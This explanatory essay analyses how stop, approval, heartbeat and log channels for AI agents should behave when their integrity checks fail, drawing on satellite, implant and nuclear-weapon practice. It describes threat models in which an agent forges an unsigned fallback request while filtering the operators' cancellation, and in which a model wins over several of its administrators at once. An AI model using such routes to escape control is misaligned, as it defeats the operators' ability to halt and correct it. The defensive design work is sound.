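# Availability versus integrity in the channels used to oversee and shut down AI systems

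## What is an oversight channel, and what happens when its protection fails?

An oversight channel is any link that carries stop commands, approvals, heartbeats or logs between an AI system and the people or machines that oversee it. These channels matter most for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model runs code, sends mail, moves money or changes files, sometimes for hours without a person watching. An operator usually halts an agent remotely, by sending a message, so the halt depends on the message arriving and on the receiving software accepting it.

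Companies already run such channels. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that the agent needs. At OpenAI, an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

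Anyone who can send a message that an oversight channel accepts can stop the AI system or release it. Engineers therefore add integrity components, such as signature checkers, key stores, cipher modules and tamper-evident log writers, to keep false messages out. These components can break, so designers must decide what the channel does with messages it can no longer check, and whether the AI system keeps working in the meantime.

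### Four kinds of traffic

An attacker can forge a message, alter a genuine one in transit, replay one (record it and send it again later) or block one. The result depends a good deal on what the message was for.

A stop command orders an AI system to cease all or part of its work. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends that authorised overseers be able to halt either a single action or an agent's entire run. Blocking the command leaves a system running that somebody had reason to halt. Altering it can have nearly the same effect and be harder to notice, as when an order to stop 500 agents arrives as an order to stop five. Forging or replaying a command halts a system that should have kept running. A forged stop command, one that no authorised person sent, has already worked on a live agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues played the attacker for two weeks,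 and an agent accepted a shutdown order from someone who had only taken on its owner's display name and opened a new private chat. Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, cites the case as evidence that agents can obey too readily as well as resist.

An approval is consent to an action that the agent has proposed. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while running. The paper defines an approval as forgeable if an attacker can produce one without the user, substitutable if consent to one action lets a different action run, and replayable if one consent yields two executions or carries over into another session. In each case the agent does something nobody agreed to. Blocking an approval only keeps the agent waiting, which can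 cost money but is much less serious than blocking a command to stop.

So the harm from a blocked message depends on whether it restricts or releases the AI system. Losing a restricting command, which reduces what the system may do, is dangerous. With a releasing command, which restarts the system or increases what it may do, the danger is accepting a false one. Most channels will need both kinds, since a system that people can stop is of little use unless they can also restart it. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore pairs its stop mechanisms with procedures for safe resumption.

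Heartbeats are regular messages whose absence is itself a signal. Blocking them imitates a failure, and forging or replaying them hides one. (How long a silence should last before anything happens is a design problem of its own.)

Logs record what the system did. A forged or altered log gives overseers a false history, a replayed log can hide current misconduct by showing earlier, ordinary activity, and a blocked log leaves overseers without a record. Log failures can also affect stop commands. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a shutdown controller that reads task records to find related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. If the records have gaps, the controller may also interrupt unrelated tasks.

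### Availability and integrity

NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definitions of availability and integrity from federal law. Availability means ensuring "timely and reliable access to and use of information". Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and under the statute it includes authenticity, the assurance that information comes from its stated source. For an oversight channel, availability means that a message gets through when it is needed, and integrity means that the message comes from the right sender and that nobody has altered, replayed or invented it. A stop command that arrives after the damage is a failure of availability because it was not timely.

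Availability and integrity conflict, because each check that keeps false messages out must also work before a genuine message can get in.

### How a signed command is checked

The usual protection for a command is a digital signature. The operator has two matching keys, long numbers that a program generates together. The private key stays secret with the operator, and the checker at the other end holds the public key. From the private key and the text of a command, software computes the signature. If a single character of the text changes, the signature no longer matches, and without the private key nobody can, in practice, compute a new one. A command then passes through these steps:

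1. The operator's console writes the command: what to do, to which agents, until when the order is valid, and a sequence number one higher than the last.
2. The console signs this text with the private key and sends text and signature together.
3. The checker fetches the operator's public key along with its certificate, a statement from a trusted authority that the key belongs to this operator until a given date.
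4. The checker tests the signature against the text and the public key. Forged and altered commands fail here.
5. The checker compares the sequence number with the highest one it has accepted so far, and the validity period with its own clock. Replayed commands fail here.
6. If every test succeeds, the checker stores the new sequence number and hands the command on.

*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025), a paper design for shielding language models from hostile input, uses one secret key that sender and checker share, so whoever can check a message could also forge one. Instead of a sequence number, it uses a nonce, a value that the checker accepts only once, and a time window of, for example, 60 seconds. The checker immediately rejects any message that fails a test. None of these measures prevents blocking, because a signature cannot ensure that a message arrives.

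The check has three possible outcomes: valid, invalid, and no answer. There is no answer if the checker has crashed, or if it is working but cannot reach the key store and so has no public key to test against.

Other faults make the checker mark genuine commands as invalid. When a certificate expires, the signature still matches and only the date is wrong. When the operator loses the private key, the checker still works, but nobody can write a command that it will accept. A console that restarts its count from one after a reinstallation has the same effect, because every number it sends is too low. From inside the channel, these cases look like an attack, and a rule that rejects any command failing a test treats them as attacks. The opposite error occurs if a thief copies the private key, because the checker then passes forged commands as valid and no alarm sounds. A rule about what to do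 when the checker fails does not help in that case, because nothing has visibly failed.

A checker can also fail because someone attacks it. Perez recalls the Triton malware, found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, which was written to reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. It was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, present their company's own checker for agent actions and acknowledge that an attacker who can reach it may overload it. In their design, this causes an outage rather than a bypass. In any design, an attacker who can break the checker can trigger whatever response the designers chose for a broken checker. A response that looks sensible for an accidental fault, such as a failed disk, therefore also needs to be assessed against deliberate attack.

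### Why "fail open" and "fail closed" mislead

Le Guernic (2014), in *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis*, distinguishes two older engineering terms for behaviour under faults, which people often mix up: fail-safe and fail-secure. When parts of a system fail, it is fail-safe if it still meets its safety requirements, which protect the surroundings from the system, and fail-secure if it still meets its security requirements, which protect its data from the surroundings. In his example, an electromagnetic lock that loses power is fail-safe if it releases, so that people can get out, and fail-secure if it stays shut, so that thieves cannot get in. A building can be both, with office doors that release and document safes that stay locked. Both terms cover only faults, and Le Guernic treats resistance to active attackers separately.

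The building can meet both its safety and security requirements because they apply to different doors. In an oversight channel, both apply to the same path. For safety, a stop command must get through even when the checker is down, but for security, no unchecked command may get through.

The terms "fail open" and "fail closed" do not settle what should happen when a stop channel's protection fails, because people apply them to different things. For a network gateway, a security guide reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015) defines secure failure as denying all further traffic. If a stop channel followed that rule, a failed checker would cause it to reject every order to halt, and the agents would keep working. Dobrin and Chmiel instead apply "fail-closed" to the agent's own actions. If the checker is unreachable or returns something unreadable, the agent must not take that action, and if the checker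 stays unreachable, the agent must halt everything of consequence. Schwarz uses "fail-safe" for a rule that blocks a request whenever the system cannot write its log, which a gateway engineer would more likely call failing closed.

### Four responses

When the channel's checker is down, the channel can accept no commands, all commands, or only commands that restrict the AI system. Separately, the AI system can keep running or halt. Four of these combinations are worth naming.

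| Response | Channel | AI system | Protects | Exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and run | Rejects all messages | Keeps working | The work, against forged commands of every kind | People, to a system they cannot stop through this channel |
| Close and halt | Rejects all messages | Stops | People, against a system running without oversight | The work, to every fault in the checker and to anyone who can break it |
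| Open fallback | Accepts all messages unchecked | Keeps working until told otherwise | The operators' power to stop, approve and restart | Everything, to anyone who can reach the channel |
| Stop-only fallback | Accepts unchecked messages only if they restrict the AI system | Keeps working until told otherwise | The operators' power to stop, and the barrier against forged approvals and restarts | The work, to forged stops; genuine approvals and restarts must wait |

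Stop-only fallback is the closest equivalent to the building with two kinds of door. It depends on software that can distinguish a restricting command from a releasing one without the broken checker, which is easy for "halt agent 12" but harder for "replace the current instructions with these".

### Ten thousand agents

In a hypothetical case, a data centre runs 10,000 AI agents that write code, answer customers and reconcile accounts. Operators stop them with signed commands, which all pass through one signature checker. One night the checker fails, and nobody yet knows whether the cause is a bad disk or an intruder. Twenty minutes later, a monitor reports that 300 of the agents are deleting customer records. The operator on duty signs a stop command and sends it.

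Under close and run, the channel rejects the command and the deletions continue. If each agent takes one action a minute, which is an assumed and probably low rate, the 300 agents complete 9,000 actions in the half hour that a repair might take. Under close and halt, all 10,000 agents had already stopped at three o'clock, so the deletions never began. But the night's work of the other 9,700 agents was also lost, possibly because of a simple disk fault. Under open fallback, the operator's stop command succeeds, but an intruder could also restart the same 300 agents or approve a payment. Under stop-only fallback, the stop command succeeds and the intruder's restart command fails, but an intruder could halt the other 9,700 agents one by one or all together.

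Shutdown is harder to protect when agents start other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to others, pass its own shutdown on to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit so that sub-agents left without an orchestrator eventually stop on their own. If the sub-agents trust the orchestrator, one forged shutdown order sent to it shuts them all down. If each sub-agent checks the operator's signature itself, a failed checker can keep the order from taking effect on the sub-agents even when the orchestrator has received it.

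Counting the agent's actions also understates the harm from delay because, as *Safe AI Evaluation* warns, shutdown cannot necessarily undo what an agent has already changed in another organisation's systems. The operator can use cruder means to halt an agent, by revoking a credential or severing a connection. These work whatever the model produces because, as Perez points out, an agent acts only through conventional software. But the order to revoke a credential is also a message, and in many data centres it will pass through a checker too.

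## How have other fields handled a control link whose protection has failed?

This problem is severe for spacecraft operators because they control satellites entirely by radio and can rarely send anyone to repair them. They send commands to the satellite (telecommands) and receive measurements and status reports from it (telemetry). Many operators encrypt and authenticate their telecommands so that outsiders cannot control the satellite. A cipher module on board must decrypt and check each command before the satellite carries it out.

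Radiation and poor temperature control in orbit can break the module that decrypts a satellite's commands. *Toward Secure Operation and Management (O&M) of Satellite Constellations* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when all the backup modules have failed too, or when the software that calls them is faulty. The satellite keeps running but rejects every command because it cannot decrypt any of them. An order to switch off decryption would restore control, but the satellite would have to decrypt that order first, and nobody can reach the satellite to repair it. The consequences range from the satellite pointing the wrong way to its operators losing it altogether.

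### Two ways out of the deadlock

Satellite operators prepare for this case with a fallback to safe mode. The term usually means that a satellite shuts down everything except the functions it needs to survive, but Huang and colleagues also use it for a state of the command link. In that state, the link may accept commands under a preset default key, or it may accept plaintext commands with no authentication. A link that accepts plaintext from anyone is an open fallback, and it is difficult to decide what may trigger it.

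A timeout is one possible trigger. The satellite runs a timer that restarts whenever a valid command arrives, and if the timer reaches a preset limit, the satellite falls back to safe mode on its own. An attacker gains little from this, because the ground's regular encrypted commands keep restarting the timer, and he would have to suppress them all for the whole period. The price is delay. A satellite with a broken cipher stays out of control until the timer runs out, however urgently it needs a command. (Timers that halt a machine after a silence, instead of opening its command link, raise different problems.)

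The alternative is a backdoor command, which the satellite accepts in plaintext and without authentication even while its cipher is working. It takes effect at once, so operators can use it as soon as they notice the fault. But anyone else who learns the format can also use it at any time during the mission. Protection therefore depends on keeping the format secret for the life of the satellite, and the operators reveal it to any eavesdropper the first time they send the command.

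### What the space standards allow

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), through which space agencies set common data standards, leaves much of this choice to each mission. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) reproduces requirements that its working group settled in 2012. Under these requirements, each command link has a clear mode, which leaves the data unchanged, and a secure mode, which authenticates commands and can also encrypt them. A mission may limit clear mode to work on the ground before launch, extend it to emergencies in orbit, or let controllers select it at any time.

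Controllers may select clear mode only by a secure command. This rule excludes the plaintext backdoor, and Huang and colleagues report that separate CCSDS guidance from 2019 also advises against one. But the rule does not help a satellite in deadlock, because a failed cipher module cannot verify a secure command. The satellite can then enter clear mode only by switching automatically. A mission can authorise this switch after certain events, including an emergency, entry into safe mode or the expiry of the command timer. It can also forbid the switch entirely.

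For missions that forbid it, the list includes a compromise called Reduced Secure Mode. The satellite stops encrypting but still authenticates, and it drops replay protection or accepts commands out of sequence. It may also accept a few low-priority commands in plaintext if they can't endanger the satellite or the mission. Like stop-only fallback, this sorts commands by the worst a forger could do with them. However, Reduced Secure Mode still needs a working authenticator for everything important, so it rescues a satellite if only its sequence counter or encryption has failed, but not if its whole cipher module is dead.

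CCSDS marks several of these requirements as only partly met. The published protocol is compatible with all of the arrangements but does not define the commands for switching between them. Two satellites that follow the protocol may therefore respond in opposite ways to the same module failure.

The protocol also leaves some messages unauthenticated by design. Many missions use a retransmission procedure in which the ground resends command frames that did not arrive intact. If the satellite ran the replay check before this procedure, it would reject every resent frame as an attack, which CCSDS warns could eventually block the link. The satellite therefore runs the retransmission procedure before the security check, so the messages that control retransmission never reach the check. An attacker could forge these messages to interrupt a session. CCSDS accepts this risk because the legitimate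 operator can always reset the procedure, which makes the outage temporary. The same exemption would be harder to defend for a message whose effects nobody could reverse.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization approaches the problem through availability. Its operability standard (ECSS, 2025) requires that no telecommand ever lead to a permanent loss of the ability to command the satellite, and that operators be able to regain access after every configuration change the mission specifies. Applied to the deadlock, these rules imply that a satellite ordered into secure mode with a faulty cipher must have some way to recover. ECSS does not prescribe how to secure that recovery path. It asks for a level of security "commensurate with the mission needs" and recommends the CCSDS protocol.

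Some of the ECSS rules limit the damage from a wrong command without identifying its sender. Mission-critical functions can require two independent commands, one to arm and one to fire. A command must keep the same meaning throughout the mission, which rules out toggles that switch a device on the first time and off the second. Repeating a command must also do no permanent harm. These rules guard mainly against accidents, since an attacker who can forge the arming command can usually forge the firing command too. The ban on toggles would still be worth copying in a stop channel for AI agents, where an anxious operator may well send the same order repeatedly.

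### Safe mode as a target

A fallback that removes protection from the command link gives attackers a reason to trigger it. In what Huang and colleagues call the Safe-Mode Downgrade attack, an attacker who has neither broken the cipher nor obtained the key sends a forged fallback request to a healthy satellite. The satellite then drops its protection and accepts whatever the attacker sends next.

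An attacker may not even need a backdoor command. *Disable/Bypass Encryption* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft maintained by the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, warns against fault management that an attacker can turn against the satellite. One of its examples is a satellite that bypasses encryption in safe mode. An attacker who can provoke an ordinary fault, for instance by manoeuvring another object close to the satellite, can push it into safe mode and so obtain an unprotected link.

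Safe mode gives attackers a good opportunity to target a satellite. They can often tell that a satellite is in safe mode because it turns towards the sun, its signal slows, or its operators ask for emergency antenna time and publish a notice about the anomaly. According to the Aerospace Corporation, many satellites in safe mode also accept a special set of recovery commands and relax their limits on command size, rate and timing. Controllers receive less telemetry than usual and expect odd resets and software uploads, so a malicious upload looks like part of the recovery.

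The organisation advises that spacecraft have no mode in which anyone can disable the cryptography on the command link, which is stricter than the CCSDS requirements. It accepts backdoor commands only for emergency access, and only where the mission appropriately restricts who may give them. The catalogue also describes a "cyber-safe mode" for suspected attacks, in which the satellite runs from a protected copy of its software with authentication and encryption still on.

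A more careful sentence in that guidance says that a satellite must not drop authentication "solely because safe-mode has been activated". This rightly rules out a design in which a power fault or a stuck wheel makes the satellite accept unauthenticated commands, because those faults leave the cipher intact. The sentence is less clear about what should happen when the cipher itself has failed. A mission that followed the stricter rule in that case would have to rely entirely on spare modules, and would lose the satellite if the last one failed.

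### Keeping a weaker check

Designers can keep an older or simpler check in reserve, which gives them an option between full protection and none. The datasheet for the *MA28140*, a telecommand decoder chip for satellites, describes two authentication keys of 2,940 bits each. Operators use the programmable key for all normal work and can replace it in flight. The fixed key is stored in read-only memory and used at start-up and for emergency recovery. If a failed update corrupts the programmable key, the ground can still authenticate commands with the fixed key, which an attacker does not have.

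Savchenko (2025), in *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry*, applies similar thinking to emergency messages from a satellite. His scheme keeps authenticated encryption on but avoids relying on the components most likely to be unavailable in a crisis. Sender and receiver share a key in advance, so neither has to contact a certificate authority. Each message carries a timestamp and a counter, and the receiver normally rejects anything more than two seconds old. If the satellite's clock fails, this rule rejects genuine messages, so ground control can temporarily rely on the counter alone. The protection increases a message from 250 to 448 bits, which adds only about 21 milliseconds of transmission time at the data rate he assumes.

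Both designs deal with lost keys, unreachable authorities and bad clocks, which are also common faults of a signature checker in a data centre. Neither helps if the hardware that computes the check has failed, and nor do the light protections that Huang and colleagues suggest for plaintext mode. A timestamp or sequence number in each frame makes it harder for an outsider to replay recorded frames, but someone who knows the protocol can write a new frame with the right number.

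### A fallback that the ground can cancel

For when a cipher module fails, Huang and colleagues propose a compromise between the timeout and the backdoor, which they call M-delayed fallback. The satellite accepts an unauthenticated request to fall back but waits for a period of length M before acting on it, and ground control can cancel the request during that time. They also pool spare cipher modules, so the fallback should seldom be necessary.

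Suppose first that the cipher really has failed. The ground sends a request, which arrives at time T0. Nobody cancels it, so the satellite switches to plaintext at T0 + M.

Now suppose the cipher is working and an attacker sends the request, which arrives at T2. The satellite reports the request to the ground at T3. The control centre checks the report against its records, finds that it never made the request, and sends a cancellation, so the satellite is still in ciphered mode at T2 + M.

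The arrangement works because a healthy satellite can decrypt messages that a broken one cannot. In ciphered mode, the satellite accepts only encrypted and authenticated data apart from the fallback request, so a cancellation presumably has to pass through the cipher. If the cipher has failed, the cancellation cannot get through and the window always runs out, as it should. If the satellite accepted cancellations in plaintext, an attacker could keep a broken satellite locked forever by cancelling every genuine request.

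Huang and colleagues assess the mechanism by two measures. Timeliness is the time from the onset of the cipher fault until the satellite has switched to plaintext. Exploitability is the likelihood that an attacker can use the fallback to compromise operations while the cipher is working normally. Lengthening the window gives the ground more time to detect a forgery, which lowers exploitability, but it delays every genuine recovery by the same amount.

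The two older designs correspond to different values of M. With M = 0, the satellite obeys the request immediately and nobody can cancel it, which is the backdoor command. With M equal to the timeout's preset limit, the delayed fallback corresponds to the timeout, which acts like a fallback request that is always pending and that every valid command cancels and renews. Unlike the delayed fallback, though, a timeout needs no request, so it still works if the ground has lost its transmitter or has not noticed the fault.

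Noticing the fault can take longer than M, and that time counts toward timeliness. ECSS requires satellites to send high-priority telemetry, typically generated by hardware, on the state of the computer and the command equipment whenever a transmitter is active, even if the main software is not running. Without telemetry like this, controllers may spend hours working out whether the cipher has failed or the antenna is pointing the wrong way.

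### How long should the window be?

Huang and colleagues give no value for M and do not simulate the fallback. The following figures are therefore an illustration, with invented inputs. Suppose that cancelling a forged request takes 10 minutes on average, counting the report, the decision and the transmission, and that the time varies according to an exponential distribution. The probability that no cancellation arrives within M minutes, and that the forgery succeeds, is then

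P(M) = e^(−M/10).

| Window M | Chance that one forged request succeeds | Forged requests needed for a better than even chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 100% | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 14 |
| 60 minutes | 0.25% | 280 |

The right-hand column assumes that the attempts are independent. It matters because the attacker can keep trying, and Huang and colleagues consider a persistent attacker the more realistic threat. Each forged request forces the ground to send another cancellation. They suggest that the ground change the format of the fallback request so that the attacker has to discover it again. They argue that this favours the defender, but leave the details to future work.

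The best M depends on how often each kind of event occurs and what it costs. Suppose that genuine cipher failures occur f times a year and each minute without control costs c, while forged requests arrive a times a year and a successful one costs L. The yearly cost that depends on M is f·c·M + a·L·e^(−M/10), which is lowest when

M = 10 × ln(a·L / (10·f·c)).

If there is one genuine failure every ten years, there are ten forged requests a year, and a successful forgery does the same harm as 1,000 minutes without control, the best window is about 92 minutes. If a minute without control did ten times as much harm, the best window would shrink by only 23 minutes. Operators could misjudge the number of forged requests or the harms by a factor of ten and still choose a reasonable M, provided that cancellations arrive reliably.

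Operators of a single satellite in low orbit often could not respond before the window closed. Savchenko says a contact with a ground station typically lasts 5 to 15 minutes and assumes an orbit of about 90 minutes. An attacker with a transmitter elsewhere could send a request just after a contact ended, and a 60-minute window would close before the satellite came back into range. The window, M, would have to be longer than the longest gap between contacts plus the time needed to react. Huang and colleagues have in mind a constellation whose satellites relay messages to each other, so the ground can reach any of them at almost any time.

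### Is blocking harder than forging?

The delayed fallback also works only if the attacker cannot stop the cancellation. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that, in satellite communications, forging a message is relatively easy but blocking regular messages is much harder. They conclude that an attacker is very unlikely to inject a false request and also block both the status report and the cancellation throughout the window.

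An attacker could succeed by blocking either the status report or the cancellation. If the status report never arrives, ground controllers do not know that there is anything to cancel, and if the cancellation never arrives, it has no effect. Controllers can close part of this gap by treating missing telemetry as an alarm, but they should then expect false alarms whenever reception is poor.

The premise is still plausible for radio links, because forgery takes a transmitter and knowledge of the format, while blocking means overpowering a signal throughout the window. The security protocol does not make blocking harder, because CCSDS explicitly leaves jamming and signal blocking outside its scope. It refers missions to other measures, such as spreading the signal over many frequencies in a pattern known only to the operators. ECSS likewise concedes that a satellite cannot be expected to withstand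 malicious dazzling of its uplink.

The premise could be backwards for an AI agent inside the network that carries its commands. If the agent has administrator rights on a router or on its own host, a single filtering rule lets it discard messages for an hour as easily as for a minute. Forging a signed command would still be hard, but the design deliberately leaves one command unsigned, the fallback request. The agent could therefore forge that request, drop the warning to the operators and wait for M to pass.

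Let b be the probability that the attacker blocks the exchange for the whole window. A forged request then succeeds with probability b + (1 − b)·e^(−M/10). If b is 20%, the probability is 24% at M = 30 and just over 20% at M = 60, and making the window even longer can't bring it below 20%. A longer window may also reduce b if the attacker is jamming the link, because he has to transmit for longer and risks discovery, but it doesn't reduce b if he is using a filtering rule.

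Huang and colleagues also assume that the channels inside the satellite are trustworthy, which they say fails if an attacker fully compromises the satellite. That assumption is doubtful from the start for an AI agent that can edit files and settings on its own host. A safer rule for such a network would be to fall back only after a positive confirmation and to treat silence as a refusal. But the confirmation then needs a route that depends on neither the broken checker nor the network the agent can alter, and without one the deadlock returns.

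Speed is easier to improve. In the example of the 10,000 agents, a 30-minute window would be no quicker than waiting for the repair. However, the formula depends only on the ratio of M to the average cancellation time. If an automatic monitor cancelled forged requests in 10 seconds on average, a one-minute window would give the same 0.25% as a one-hour window does with human controllers.

### Implants that open to anyone close by

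Implanted pacemakers and defibrillators receive radio commands from a programmer, the console clinicians use to read and change their settings. Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues (2008), in *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, tested a commercial defibrillator in the laboratory. They used a software radio at short range to read patient data, change the therapy settings and make the device deliver a shock of a kind that can induce a dangerous heart rhythm. Requiring a secret key would prevent this, but it could also shut out an emergency department treating an unconscious patient whose own clinic, perhaps in another country, holds the key.

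Clinicians can already change how implanted pacemakers and defibrillators behave without a key. In a consensus statement on managing these devices around surgery, Crossley, Poole and colleagues (2011) describe holding a magnet over the chest, which makes most defibrillators suspend their shocks and most pacemakers pace at a fixed rate. The device doesn't check who is holding the magnet, so access depends on physical closeness rather than a signature. Most models return to their earlier behaviour when the magnet is removed. The magnet resembles a stop-only fallback, except that suspending a defibrillator is itself dangerous for a patient who needs a shock.

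Denning, Fu and Kohno (2008), in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder*, proposed opening the full command link by a similar physical act. The patient wears an external device that screens communication with the implant. When a clinician takes it off, the implant accepts commands from any programmer. This fallback is open, but the patient or a bystander would probably notice someone removing the device. It is again vulnerable to blocking, because an attacker can jam the signal between the two devices from a distance, which has the same effect as removing the external one.

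### Nuclear weapons that stay locked

Feaver (1992), in *Guarding the Guardians*, describes the control of nuclear weapons as an "always/never" dilemma: the weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. One way to meet the second requirement is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. President Kennedy's National Security Action Memorandum 160 of June 1962 committed the United States to fitting these locks to the nuclear weapons it assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, so the locks had to work even against people who had physical possession of the weapons.

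If the lock breaks, the weapon stays locked. Later versions also shut out the user after a limited number of wrong codes, so a thief cannot arm the weapon. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) describes the same preference for a disabled weapon in the protection against accidents. A strong link isolates the firing circuit until it receives a unique signal. Engineers choose the weak link, a component essential to detonation, to fail early in a fire, so the weapon should become useless before the heat can destroy the strong link.

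This favours "never" in each weapon, and planners recover much of "always" by having many weapons and several routes for sending orders. That was harder with submarines, because one that could not receive the code would have lost the use of all its missiles at once. For decades the US Navy therefore did without permissive action links on its submarine-launched missiles and instead required several crew members to act together.

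### Repair, access and the cost of silence

The differences between these fields depend mostly on whether anyone can repair the link, who can reach it, and what happens while nothing is sent over it.

| Machine | Repair | Who can attack the link | Cost of silence | Usual response to failed protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Almost never possible in orbit | Anyone with a transmitter and the command format | Possible loss of the satellite | Open the link after a delay, or keep a weaker check |
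| Cardiac implant | May require surgery | Someone near the patient | Possible death within minutes | Give access to whoever is physically close |
| Nuclear weapon | Technicians can retrieve and repair it | People who hold the weapon | One weapon among many does not fire | Stay locked |

AI agents in a data centre match none of the rows. Engineers can often replace a failed signature checker within minutes or hours, so they lack the satellite operator's main reason for opening the command link to everyone. As with a nuclear weapon, the attacker may already be on the inside. But a locked weapon does nothing, whereas an agent can keep running after its command link is closed, so the equivalent response is to close the link and halt the agent.

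A cheaper precaution, similar to the clinician's magnet for implants, is to let an operator walk up to the machines and switch them off without a cryptographic key. This only helps if somebody knows which machines the agents are running on, and if the building's electronic door locks don't depend on the same broken key store.

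## Should a stop command be obeyed when nobody can check who sent it?

An operator can switch off a machine in person without a signature. While the signature checker is down, a fallback that accepts unsigned stop commands, but no other unsigned commands, lets anyone who can reach the channel do the same remotely.

A channel that cannot tell genuine orders from forged ones should obey stop commands, because operators can recover from a forged stop but may lose control of their agents after a forged release. If a forger halts all 10,000 agents in the hypothetical data centre, their work stops until engineers repair the checker and the operators can send a signed restart. The outage may be expensive, but afterwards the operators control the same agents, with the same permissions, as before. If a forger instead restarts the 300 agents that were deleting customer records, the deletions continue,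 and halting the agents later doesn't bring the records back. A forged release may even remove the means of correcting it, for example by letting an agent change its own permissions.

That reasoning assumes that operators can reverse a forged stop and that a halted system does no harm in the meantime, but neither is certain. If anyone can send a stop command, an attacker can use it to harm the people who depend on the system.

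### Which commands restrict?

A command's name does not reliably indicate its effect. In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria (2010) examined "smart" electricity meters that a supplier can disconnect remotely. They point out that a supplier could also cut off a prepayment customer without a switch-off command, by sending the meter a very high tariff that would soon exhaust the customer's credit.

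For AI agents, mistaking a command that loosens control for one that tightens it is more dangerous than the reverse. "Halt agent 12" looks like a restriction, but agent 12 may review the other agents' payments. If the others wait for its approval, halting it stops them all. If they go ahead when no reviewer answers, halting it lets them pay without review. A fallback that accepts only stop commands therefore needs a short list of commands that engineers have examined in advance. The list should not include halting a reviewer or monitor unless the agents under review halt too.

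Some restrictions are also impossible to reverse. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor with six levels of isolation. The hypervisor is a layer of hardware and software between an AI model and everything outside it. At the standard level, the model works normally under supervision. Probation limits its inputs and outputs or adds logging. At the severed level, the model loses all outside connections but stays powered so its supervisors can examine it. The offline level cuts the power and disconnects the cables, but technicians can undo this. Decapitation damages the cables, and immolation destroys the hardware by fire, flooding or similar means.

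The software part of the hypervisor can move a model to a stricter level on its own but never to a looser one. If one of its internal checks fails unexpectedly, it reboots into the offline level. A software fault should therefore interrupt service without causing a loss of control, but anyone who can trigger the fault can cause an outage.

### Three votes to tighten, five to loosen

Seven human administrators can loosen or tighten the model's isolation from a control console. At least five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. Mickens and colleagues chose these thresholds to favour safety and to withstand a model that has manipulated some of the administrators.

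Suppose that each administrator is reachable in time with probability 0.8 and corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. (Both figures are invented for illustration.) The probability that at least k of the seven are reachable is

A(k) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.8^i × 0.2^(7−i), summed from i = k to i = 7,

where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven. The probability that at least k are corrupt, and can forge a decision between them, has the same form with 0.05 and 0.95 in place of 0.8 and 0.2.

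| Votes required | Enough administrators are reachable | Enough are corrupt to forge the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 30% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 4.4% |
| 3 (Guillotine's stop) | 99.5% | 0.38% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 0.019% |
| 5 (Guillotine's release) | 85.2% | 0.0006% |
| 7 | 21% | less than 0.0000001% |

If Guillotine required four votes for everything, a stop would be unavailable about seven times as often as under its actual rules, and a forged release would be about 32 times as likely. The drawbacks of the actual rules are that a forged stop is about 19 times as likely as it would be with four votes, and about one genuine release in seven has to wait until more administrators can be found.

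The wait may be much longer after a forged stop. Three corrupt administrators can halt the model and then block its restart, because a release takes five administrators and only four others remain. The outage lasts until somebody replaces at least one of the three. A forged stop is therefore harder to reverse than the simple case for obeying it assumes.

Under the rule as Mickens and colleagues state it, three votes are also enough for the two destructive levels, so three administrators could order the data centre flooded. The argument for a low threshold doesn't apply to these levels, because three votes are already enough to disconnect the model and cut its power. Requiring more votes to destroy the hardware would delay only the step that nobody can undo.

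All these figures assume that each administrator is won over independently of the others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one convincing message, or one intruder in the company's chat system, wins over all seven at once. The chance of a forged release then rises from 0.0006% to about 1%, and raising the threshold from five to six barely changes it. An AI model that talks to all its administrators would have an obvious way to win them all over.

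### When the vote counter fails

Guillotine counts the votes for a release in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and checks signatures. Mickens and colleagues don't specify what happens when this module fails. The effect of a failure depends on whether the module also counts the votes for a stop.

If the module counts only release votes, its failure blocks releases but not stops, so Guillotine would already have a stop-only fallback. If the module also counts stop votes, the console would not act after the module failed, even if all seven administrators agreed to stop the model. The automatic protections would remain, including the rule that the model goes offline when the console and the hypervisor lose contact. But a console can stay in contact while its vote counter is broken, and people most need to order a stop themselves when the automatic detector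 has missed something.

One remedy is to let a single administrator stop the model while the module is down. In the example, that raises the chance that corrupt administrators can force a stop from 0.38% to 30%. A fallback that accepts a stop command from anyone is weaker still, because people outside the company who can reach the channel could also force a stop. A better remedy is to keep the three-person rule but count the votes by simpler means, such as seven key switches wired so that any three cut the power. The switches would be a weaker check kept as a backup, like the fixed key in a satellite's decoder.

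### An off switch in every home

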